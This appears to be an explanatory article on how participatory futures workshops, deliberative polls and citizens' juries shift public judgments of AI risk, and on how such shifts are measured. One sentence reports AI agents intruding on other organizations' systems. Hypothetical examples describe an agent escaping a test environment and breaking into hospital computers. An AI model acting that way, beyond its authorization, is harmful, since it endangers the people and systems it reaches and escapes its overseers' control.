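# Do participatory futures workshops change how people judge AI risk?

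## How deliberation and futures exercises work, and how a change in judgment is measured

Deliberative polls, citizens' juries and futures workshops are meetings in which members of the public learn about a subject, discuss it and say what they think should happen. A mini-public is a group chosen, usually by lot, to represent a wider population at such a meeting. All three kinds of meeting predate the current worry about artificial intelligence. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, came up with the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have since run more than 150, on subjects ranging from Korean unification to the fate of a football stadium in Poznan.

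Companies and governments now put questions about AI to mini-publics too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, in which Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. A year later, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens delivered 23 recommendations on strengthening democratic life. AI was among their main topics, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. Landemore and Tang (2026) go further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace at which the most advanced systems develop.

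If people leave a deliberation or futures exercise more worried about AI, their concerns may influence a law or the rules a company trains its models to follow. So it matters whether the exercise changed their judgment, or whether they were reacting to bad news about AI or just being polite to the organizers. Finding out requires careful attention to what happens during the exercise, and even more to what counts as a change in judgment.

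### Three formats, from recruitment to output

A deliberative poll surveys a random or representative sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the topic in small groups and question experts. For the November 2025 forum, which was a deliberative poll, the organizers recruited 503 people as representative samples of the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) sets out the guiding questions, which concerned how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Academics and outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants then talked in small groups on an online platform that manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet participants to speak. They also questioned experts in live sessions.

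In the standard procedure, each member of the sample answers the same survey questions before deliberation and again at the end. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab treats the difference between the two sets of answers as the conclusion the public would reach if people had the chance to become better informed. This follows only if the sample resembles the public and the briefing is balanced. The method also needs a fairly large sample, and Involve's practitioner guide, *Deliberative Polling*, gives a range of around 100 to 600 people.

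A citizens' jury is a much smaller, demographically mixed panel. The organizers usually set a question, and the jurors hear and cross-examine witnesses over several days, then debate their recommendations until enough of them can accept the text. IPPOSI, an Irish platform for patient organisations, science and industry, convened a jury on AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a jury of 24 people, representative of the Irish population, that ran from September to December 2024. The jury produced 25 recommendations and, according to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare*, an open letter to two ministers setting out the need for a regulator.

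A text like that records what the jurors could agree to write down, so it doesn't show how much any one juror's views changed. Percentages would not help much either, because with 24 people, one juror changing sides shifts the figure by about four points.

A futures workshop is a facilitated session in which participants build, act out or respond to scenarios. A scenario is a concrete account of one possible future, not a forecast. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, describe the Global AI Dialogues, a series that brought together 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. The organizers invited some people and let others sign up, then picked semi-randomly from everyone who registered so that each group mixed genders, ages and levels of AI knowledge. Participants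 chose in advance whether to discuss generative AI or facial processing technologies.

Participants received expert-vetted reading material one to two weeks before the workshop, which lasted six hours (three and a half in Japan). The day began with a survey of how people saw AI, followed by short talks and a second survey about their experience with the technology. Then groups of mostly four to seven people tried out freely available tools and picked a "what if" question, such as what would happen if generative AI became established in public services. They mapped the direct consequences first, then the indirect ones that might follow. For example, a group might write "faster replies to benefit claims" and, branching off it, "fewer clerks who can spot a mistake". Facilitators also handed out cards with risks taken from academic literature.

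Each group next voted on which consequences mattered most, rated their likelihood and impact, and identified who had a stake in them. The last exercise was backcasting, in which people describe a future they would like and work backwards to the measures that would lead to it. The groups presented their results to each other, and a final survey collected individual reflections. The exercises mainly produced a set of risks, requirements and proposed measures. Ullstein and colleagues describe no control group, and the risk cards make it hard to treat the lists as the participants' unprompted fears, because a group that has just read a card about surveillance will probably list surveillance.

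Role-playing exercises, also known as tabletop exercises, are futures workshops too. Each player takes the role of, say, a government, an AI company or a regulator. A facilitator announces an event, the players decide how to respond, and the facilitator works out the consequences and moves the game forward in time. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) thinks that no tool can reliably predict where AI is going, but that workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising ways of exploring it. They can widen the range of futures people have considered and give them a shared language for discussing which ones to avoid. That survey of methods led to a game called Intelligence Rising. What players say during a game is not evidence of what they believe, because someone playing a minister may be defending a policy they dislike.

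A deliberative poll measures opinion, a citizens' jury writes recommendations, and participants in a futures workshop explore possibilities. Some organizers combine these formats. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland with 20 proposals from an assembly of 40 citizens. Only the deliberative poll includes repeated measurement by design, so anyone who wants to know whether a jury or a workshop changed people's minds has to add repeated surveys.

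### Four kinds of risk judgment

The surveys also have to ask about the right thing. "Risk judgment" can mean a person's view of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how much it worries them, or what should be done about it. Suppose the harm is an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. Four questions about it would be:

- What is the chance that this happens in your country within five years? (likelihood)
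- If it happened, how badly would it hurt patients, from 0 to 10? (severity)
- How much does it worry you, from 0 to 10? (worry)
- Should the law require an outside test before a company releases such an agent? (what should be done)

The answers can move in different directions. For example, a participant might start out putting the likelihood at 20% and the severity at 8. At the event, a security researcher explains how often agents have already gotten into systems without authorization, and a hospital manager explains that the wards can work on paper for several days. Afterward, the participant puts the likelihood at 40% and the severity at 5. They are a little less worried because the hospital has a plan, but they support the outside test more because break-ins now seem more likely.

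Perceived likelihood doubled while perceived severity and worry fell, so neither "the event made people more concerned" nor "the event reassured people" would be a good summary. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a small rise, from 1.6 to 2.0, but probably few people form their worries that way. Ordinary polling also shows that people judge different aspects of AI differently. Respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, concerned about jobs, and in favor of slowing development but not of stopping it.

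Question wording matters as well. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which the share of American adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Each pollster worded the question differently. The polls differed in other ways too, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large is reason enough to keep the questions identical before and after an event. Even with identical questions, the average answer can stay the same while people's views grow further apart, so researchers measure polarization separately.

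### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose participants in an event rate their worry about AI at 5.0 out of 10 beforehand and 6.0 afterwards. The one-point rise doesn't by itself show that the event made them more worried.

People's answers can change between surveys taken before and after a workshop for reasons other than the workshop. One is panel conditioning, a change in answers that comes from taking the same survey twice. Someone who has just answered thirty questions about AI may start noticing stories about it, or may have thought about it for the first time. Another reason is the news. In the months before October 2026, as Hendrix recounts, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems, and industry leaders called for slower AI development. If a workshop had held its first survey in August and its second in late September, the difference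 between them would have reflected these events as well as the workshop.

The usual remedy for both is a control group: comparable people who answer the same surveys at the same times but do not take part. Researchers then subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

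If worry rose from 5.0 to 6.0 in the workshop group and from 5.0 to 5.4 in the control group over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the workshop is (6.0 − 5.0) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 0.6. The other 0.4 of the workshop group's increase would presumably have happened without the workshop. All the figures here are invented.

The two groups can start from different places. The estimate would still be 0.6 if the controls had gone from 4.5 to 4.9. But the method assumes that, without the workshop, the participants would have changed as much as the controls did, and self-selection can make this false. People who volunteer to spend a weekend talking about AI are not typical. Perhaps many of them signed up just after a frightening story, and their worry would have faded by itself. The controls had no such spike in worry, so their answers would not show it fading, and the estimate would be too low.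 The best solution is to recruit volunteers first and then randomly choose which of them attend. If that isn't possible, researchers can at least check how similar the groups were at the start, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) did for the Meta Community Forum, a deliberative poll about AI chatbots.

Drop-out can bias the measured change if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* on a deliberative poll with 570 people in the treatment and control groups, of whom 271 completed the survey after deliberation. If five people rate their worry at 4 and five rate it at 6, the average is 5.0. If three of the less worried people then leave, the average of the remaining seven is 5.4, even though nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answer removes this error. But the comparison still omits people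 who left because they found the event unconvincing, and they may be the ones it would have moved least. A control group offsets the problem only if it loses the same sort of people, which is unlikely when one group has to attend for a weekend and the other only has to fill in a form.

Participants may also change their answers to please the organizers, which researchers call a demand effect. They have spent time with the moderators and have probably formed a view of which answers would make the event look worthwhile. Controls who stayed at home have not, so subtracting their change doesn't remove this effect from the estimate. An active control group, whose members do something similar on another subject, is a better comparison. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* gives an example from a neighboring field, in which researchers had Americans discuss a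 policy topic with an AI model while a control group chatted with one about travel, to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of chatting with an AI. A study of an AI workshop could similarly invite the controls to a workshop on pensions. Even then, people at the AI event could guess what the hosts hoped to hear about AI.

The groups also need to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (October 2025) describes a deliberative poll with 202 participants and 273 controls across the United States, and a separate Colorado group of 52 with 67 controls. If individual changes in worry had a standard deviation of 2 points (another invented figure), an estimate of 0.6 from the national groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so it would be clearly above zero. The margin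 for the Colorado groups would be about 0.7, so the same estimate could be due to chance.

Even a sound estimate measures the combined effect of the reading, the experts, the other participants and being asked for an opinion. Gastil (2018) argues in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* that no realistic experiment can capture the full complexity of deliberation, though dozens of more limited studies have revealed informative patterns. Researchers can vary one part at a time, for instance by giving some people only the briefing.

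## What briefings and expert answers do to judgments about AI

In most deliberative polls and citizens' juries, people read a briefing and question experts before settling on a view. In the published deliberative polls on AI, people were mostly more favorable to it afterwards. An audience that came to hear about the danger of advanced AI was more worried afterwards. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the organizers gave people different information and asked them different questions.

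### Support for government algorithms in Norway

The clearest result comes from a deliberative poll on AI in the Norwegian public sector. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked whether public bodies should use AI in deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the researchers drew a random sample of 24,001 people and recruited 207 of them, 118 as participants and 89 as controls.

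Participants read information material and took part in an event in June or September 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT. They talked in small groups, each group voted on two questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator asked the most popular ones. They then repeated this with new discussion points. Survey respondents rated each use of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

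| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

Support rose by nearly a point for every use, while it hardly changed among the controls. On parole, the average participant went from leaning against to leaning in favor. In the study's regression model, the estimated effects are slightly higher, between 0.85 and 1.00, with 95% margins of error of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

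This is a judgment about what should be done. The questions behind these figures don't cover how often an algorithm would send a refugee to the wrong town, or how much harm that would do, so participants may have come to support the algorithms without thinking they were any safer.

Fewer than 1% of the people in the original sample took part in the study. About 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of the rest of the sample, and participants were more likely to have voted in the last national election. Weighting the answers by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but those weights don't correct for education.

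Arnesen and colleagues link the rise in support to what people had learned. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings stayed the same. But anyone who has just spent a day on a subject will probably claim to know more about it. The researchers also varied only who attended, so the event could have raised knowledge and support separately. For instance, participants might have found the experts reassuring but remembered little of what they said.

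### Meta's forum on chatbots

A much larger deliberative poll supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend in October 2023 discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people served as controls. The briefing set out arguments for and against each proposal.

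The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country: from 49.8% to 54.4% in the US, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, a re-analysis of the data by other researchers (Arnesen, Tai and Serban), starts from the premise that deliberative polling can increase optimism about AI.

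However, the measure of "positive impact" combines only three questions, about AI's impact on people's everyday life, work environment and personal life, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which used it again in a later forum. Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still think that AI is dangerous. American participants became more positive about AI in their own lives, but their belief in several harms barely changed. About half agreed, both before and after, that chatbots increase the spread of fake news, and the share who expected students to lose the ability to think critically went from 63.0% to 62.3%. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%.

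A bigger problem is that Chang and colleagues never compare the rise in positive views with the control group. They calculate difference-in-differences for 36 ratings of how chatbots should behave, but not for the positive-impact measure, which is also missing from their tables of control-group answers. The American increase of 4.6 points is therefore only a before-and-after change. The forum may have caused all of it, but the published figures can't establish that.

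Some of the 36 ratings, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), show how much a control group can matter:

| Proposal and country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed (Germany) | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| Use past conversations without informing the user (US) | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
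| Use past conversations without informing the user (Brazil) | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them (Spain) | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |

Germans who attended the deliberation turned against humanlike chatbots, but so did Germans who did not attend. The difference between the two groups' shifts, 0.19, is not statistically significant, so the German result is not clear evidence that deliberation changed people's views. In the US, participants' support for using past conversations without telling people fell, and support among the controls fell by more than a third as much.

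With 36 ratings and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 1.8 significant differences per country. The US had 4. If the ratings were independent of each other, chance would produce 4 or more about one time in ten, so the American results taken together are weak evidence that the forum changed opinions. The evidence from all four countries combined is stronger, with 30 significant differences out of 144 where chance would produce about 7. The forum probably reduced support for using past conversations without informing the user, since that support fell significantly relative to controls in Brazil, Spain and the US, and by a similar but non-significant amount in Germany.

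Drop-out adds more doubt, because only 38.9% of the people invited to the forum took part and finished, compared with 73.8% of the control group. People willing to give up a weekend may be the ones most open to changing their minds. The two groups started with similar opinions in three of the countries, but in Germany they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 ratings. A stricter analysis would follow up everyone who was invited, including those who never turned up. If the 40.6% of invited Americans who took part became 4.6 points more positive and the others didn't change, the average rise among all invited Americans would be only 1.9 points.

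Later forums have repeated the rise in positive views. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and the share of participants with positive views rose in all of them, by between 1.1 points (South Africa) and 11.8 points (Turkey). In November 2025, among 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses and other wearable devices, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. Ten rises out of ten are very unlikely to be luck, but they could still reflect participants wanting to please their hosts, which probably happened at every forum if it happened at one. For the 2025 forum, the Lab compares participants with controls only before the event.

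Some of the increase may come from people who had no opinion at the start. One proposal in the 2025 forum was that AI glasses should automatically choose what to record but ask permission first. Support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% and opposition from 29.4% to 32.9%, while "don't know" answers fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The average rating hardly moved. The same thing may have happened with the positive-impact question, but the Lab gives no "don't know" figures for it.

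Events outside the forums seem to affect judgments about AI more than the forums do. American participants in 2025 were less positive about AI after their discussions (47.2%) than those in 2023 were before theirs (49.8%). If the two samples are comparable, positivity before discussion fell by 11.6 points in two years, which is more than it rose during either forum.

### Two American polls from late 2025

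The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's national poll on AI policy, from October 2025, is the nearest American counterpart to the Norwegian study. Participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on predictive algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. They also discussed the responsibilities that developers of these systems and organizations that use them should have. The poll had a control group, so its data could be used to test whether the Norwegian result holds in another country, but the Lab's summary gives no figures for changes in opinion.

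At the November 2025 forum on AI agents, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. Meta adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries give only participants' final views, so they are not evidence that the briefing changed anything. The forum does suggest that answers depend heavily on the question. The same person would probably answer "Should an AI agent handle your money?" very differently if it ended with "if you approve each payment."

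### A talk by an advocate at Harvard

In March 2026, a public event at Harvard University moved people toward greater concern about AI, though it was a book talk with questions rather than a deliberation. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience on arrival and again at the end. Nate Soares, who was both the speaker and an author of the study, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about artificial superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

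In the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded. This measures perceived likelihood, which the deliberative polls above don't report. People picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this is only one step on the scale, because the middle answer ranges are 20 points wide and the median can only move from one midpoint to the next.

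Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments. Their average increase was 12 points, and none of them lowered their estimates. The average increase was 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs.

The study has no control group, but the two surveys were little more than an hour apart, so news about AI can't explain the change. A demand effect is a more serious worry, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that participants may have felt social pressure. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

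The audience was also atypical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument would produce the same pattern.

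### Which stage changes people's minds

None of the AI studies separates the effect of the briefing and the experts from that of discussion. The most useful evidence on this comes from three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms, held in 2013 and 2014. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the 47 jurors at four points.

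Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. On the first, the jurors heard an academic give a neutral overview of energy and climate change, then one speaker for and one against wind power, then one for and one against onshore wind farms. They questioned all five. On the second Saturday they discussed the subject and agreed on principles for deciding about wind farms. They filled in surveys at the start, after the witnesses, after the break and after the discussion.

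The researchers combined answers to several statements into three scales. The table shows average scores on the wind power and energy policy scale, which runs from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

| Jury | Start | After witnesses | After the break | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm nearby) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (wind farm proposed) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
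| Aberfeldy (large wind farm operating) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| All jurors | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

Nearly four-fifths of the overall fall happened on the day jurors heard the witnesses. The scales for local wind farms and for planning show a similar pattern. The 14 jurors in Helensburgh account for about two-thirds of the first day's fall on the energy scale, so the size of the average fall depends heavily on them. No group answered the four surveys without attending a jury. When the researchers allowed for jurors in the same town resembling each other, the evidence for the first-day falls weakened, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.12.

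The witnesses also went first, and people may change their views most on the first day, whatever happens on it. As evidence against this, Thompson and colleagues cite Canadian citizens' assemblies in which discussion came both before and after the information session, yet the information session still influenced people most. In an earlier Australian jury of 12 people, views also changed more before the formal discussion than during it.

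A briefing alone may not change people's views as much as a meeting would. In a 2011 mini-public in Ireland, participants changed their views more than a control group that received the same information packs but didn't discuss them. In Scotland, the witness day also involved a lot of discussion, as jurors chose their questions in groups and kept talking over coffee and lunch. They also knew they would have to defend their opinions later, which Thompson and colleagues think gave them a reason to pay attention to the witnesses.

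If AI exercises work in a similar way, the people who write the briefing and choose the experts influence the outcome more than the moderators do. In that case, it matters a great deal what determines which way new information shifts people's judgments.

### Does the briefing decide the direction?

The Scottish juries heard both sides, and opinion still moved against wind power, which most jurors had mildly favored at the start. Perhaps they had rarely heard a good case against wind farms, so equal time for both sides may have given them more new arguments against than for. A balanced briefing on AI could shift opinion in either direction for the same reason. People who know AI mainly from alarming headlines would hear about useful applications, and people who know it as a convenient chatbot would hear about risks they had never considered.

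Britain's GM Nation debate of 2003 consisted mainly of open public meetings about genetically modified crops. Its steering board concluded that the more people engaged with the subject, the more their attitudes hardened against the crops. But many people came to the meetings because they already had strong views, so their answers are poor evidence that the debate changed anyone's mind. The board also recruited groups of people who had not been involved before and reported growing concern among them too. This is better evidence, though the groups were small.

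The effect of a briefing depends on who hears it. With nearly the same witnesses, the Helensburgh wind-farm jury became 7.0 points more negative about wind power on the first day and the Aberfeldy jury only 1.1. Most of the people who failed to turn up in Helensburgh were moderate supporters of wind energy, and the one juror there who favored wind farms felt isolated throughout. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis that people's judgments follow the content of the briefing. A comparison of the AI studies seems to support that hypothesis, since Norwegians who considered practical uses of AI in government became more supportive and Americans who heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction became more worried. But the studies also differ in country, year, audience and survey question, so the comparison proves little.

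There is better evidence that the direction of change depends on the question, because the same people, after the same briefing, moved in different directions on different questions. In the 2025 forum on wearables, Americans became more positive about AI's impact on their own lives, but their average support for glasses that decide by themselves what to record fell from 3.1 to 2.4 out of 10, and their support for no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* reports a similar split after a deliberative forum there. Support fell for agents that respond within personal relationships without the other person's knowledge, and rose for agents that provide educational resources. An organizer could truthfully report either that deliberation made people more favorable to AI or that it made them want more limits on it.

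The rival explanation is that people change their opinions because they learn facts they didn't know or had wrong. Participants in the 2023 forum did become better informed. The share of American participants who knew that a chatbot hallucinates when it presents false information as fact rose from 34.0% to 49.6%. Participants also became more likely to agree, correctly, that chatbots replicate biases in their training data.

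Participants learned more about AI vocabulary than about how AI works. In the 2025 forum, the share who could pick the right description of "frontier AI" rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. Earlier research on whether learning drives opinion change is mixed. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of deliberative polls that found that knowledge gains had no effect on opinion change, and another in which the people who knew least at the start changed their opinions most.

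The Harvard result doesn't fit the learning explanation well. If newcomers had only been learning what well-informed people already knew, their estimates should have moved toward those people's estimates. But the newcomers started at about the same level as everyone else and ended up higher. Perhaps an argument is most persuasive when people first hear it, before they have looked for replies. It's also possible that the experts were wrong, and there were only ten of them.

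Hands-on experience may matter too. Between the two surveys of the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Some participants may have become more positive because they tried a chatbot and liked it, regardless of the briefing.

Even if people learn accurate facts from a briefing, their conclusions can depend on which facts someone chose to include. One accurate briefing on parole could explain that human officials are inconsistent, and another that an algorithm can repeat the prejudices in old decisions. Readers of the two might well disagree about what Norway should do.

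Researchers could test this by recruiting one pool of people and randomly giving each person one of two fact-checked briefings, one written by experts who are optimistic about AI and the other by experts who are worried about it. Everyone would then question the same mixed panel and answer the same questions about likelihood, severity, worry and policy. If the two groups' judgments diverged after the reading and converged after the panel, that would favor the learning explanation. If they stayed apart, the result would depend on the choice of briefing.

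## What imagining a scenario does to perceived risk

Futures workshops use scenarios, which sets them apart from deliberative polls and citizens' juries. Psychologists isolate the effect of a scenario from the effects of the reading, the experts and the discussion by giving it to people working alone and comparing them with people who did something else. In these experiments, scenarios make a risk feel closer and sometimes make it seem more likely. Their effect on what people want done about the risk ranges from none to substantial.

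### Events that are easy to picture seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no difference.

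Carroll's explanation is the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. If that's right, trying and failing to picture an event should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with an illness in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985). People who found the illness hard to imagine came to think they were less likely to catch it.

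Some AI risks are easier to picture than others. Most people can imagine a fake video of a politician, but it is harder to imagine humans gradually losing control of their institutions to software. If a facilitator asks a group to work out, without help, how today's chatbots could lead to a catastrophe, the group might therefore end up less worried than before. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI risks.

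People also treat very small probabilities differently when they can easily imagine examples. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case with a DNA match. It suggests that jurors took the defendant's claim of a coincidental match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Similarly, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per conversation might sound negligible until someone adds that a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, which makes ten failures daily.

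Feelings probably play a part too. In an experiment in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, 105 volunteers read about risky situations, such as ignoring persistent medical problems. In the imagination task, people wrote down three possible bad consequences of each situation, while the control group solved arithmetic problems. The researchers conclude that negative feelings and stress link mental images to perceived risk. But people doing arithmetic were not thinking about the danger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of picturing a bad outcome from the effect of thinking about one.

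### Detail makes a story convincing and less probable

Details make a scenario easier to picture, but each one makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Yet people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a more general claim that already includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

Suppose a workshop is considering whether an AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers within five years. The facilitator hands out a story in which an agent escapes from a company's test system, breaks into a firm that supplies hospital software, and uses that firm's access to shut down the hospital. With invented figures, the calculation is:

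- The agent escapes: 30%.
- If it escapes, it breaks into the supplier: 20%.
- If it breaks into the supplier, it shuts down the hospital: 50%.

The probability of the whole story is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 3%. If there is a 5% chance that an agent shuts down the hospital in some other way, the total probability of a shutdown is 8%. A participant who assigns a probability of 10% to the story and 8% to a shutdown has committed the conjunction fallacy, because the story can't happen without a shutdown.

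Small details also make a scenario less probable. If a writer adds ten details, each 90% likely given the rest, the probability of the full story falls to about a third of what it was (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

However, it can be reasonable to raise an estimate of the general outcome after reading a detailed story. Someone may have put the chance of a shutdown at 1% because they couldn't think of how it would happen. If they then accept that the route in the story has a 3% chance, they have to raise their overall estimate to at least 3%. Organizers could tell the two cases apart by asking everyone for two numbers, one for the story and one for the outcome by any route. Giving the story a higher number than the outcome is an error, whatever the true probability is.

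### Several futures at once

Planners often use contrasting scenarios to keep people from planning for only one future. Paul Schoemaker tested whether this works in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. For example, a student who had expected a market share of 20% to 25% might now say 15% to 30%. Schoemaker thinks scenarios offset people's overconfidence in their own forecasts through a second bias, which makes detailed stories seem more probable than they are.

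The evidence for this is mixed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that Schoemaker had no control group. They also describe a 1996 experiment with a control group, in which Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than the control group.

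Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts judging real decisions. They ran three one-day futures workshops at American transport agencies, where executives, planners and others considered investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year period. They randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts read their scenario in advance, discussed it with others who had the same one and judged how useful each investment would be in that future. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios. Each expert gave their own recommendations before the workshop, after working with the single scenario and at the end.

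Their average confidence barely changed. In the second workshop it was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 is complete certainty. Yet 198 of the 285 individual judgments changed. This doesn't directly contradict Schoemaker, since a person can become less sure of next decade's traffic and remain just as sure that a port needs a new rail line.

The experts' judgments mostly moved in the direction of their assigned scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, they became more favorable in 39 of 62 cases. When the group considered it wasteful, they became less favorable in 48 of 70. But the experts had just voted on which investments were useful, so their later recommendations matched those votes partly because people tend to stay consistent. The study also had no control group.

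Experts who began with complete certainty changed about 36% of their judgments after one scenario, whereas 71% of all judgments in the second workshop changed. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because experts who start at the top of it can't report more confidence.

In the third workshop, which is more relevant to policy, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and keeping their options open. After seeing several scenarios, they recommended the least flexible option in 50% of cases, down from 65%, and a considerably more flexible one in 23%, up from 12%. If people at an AI workshop responded similarly, they might come to prefer a regulator that can revise its rules over a fixed law, without becoming any more or less worried about AI.

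### Writing yourself into the future

In workshops, people often place themselves inside a scenario instead of just reading it. The best evidence on what this adds comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested a writing program in two randomized online experiments. The experiments were about cuts to American science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, not AI risk.

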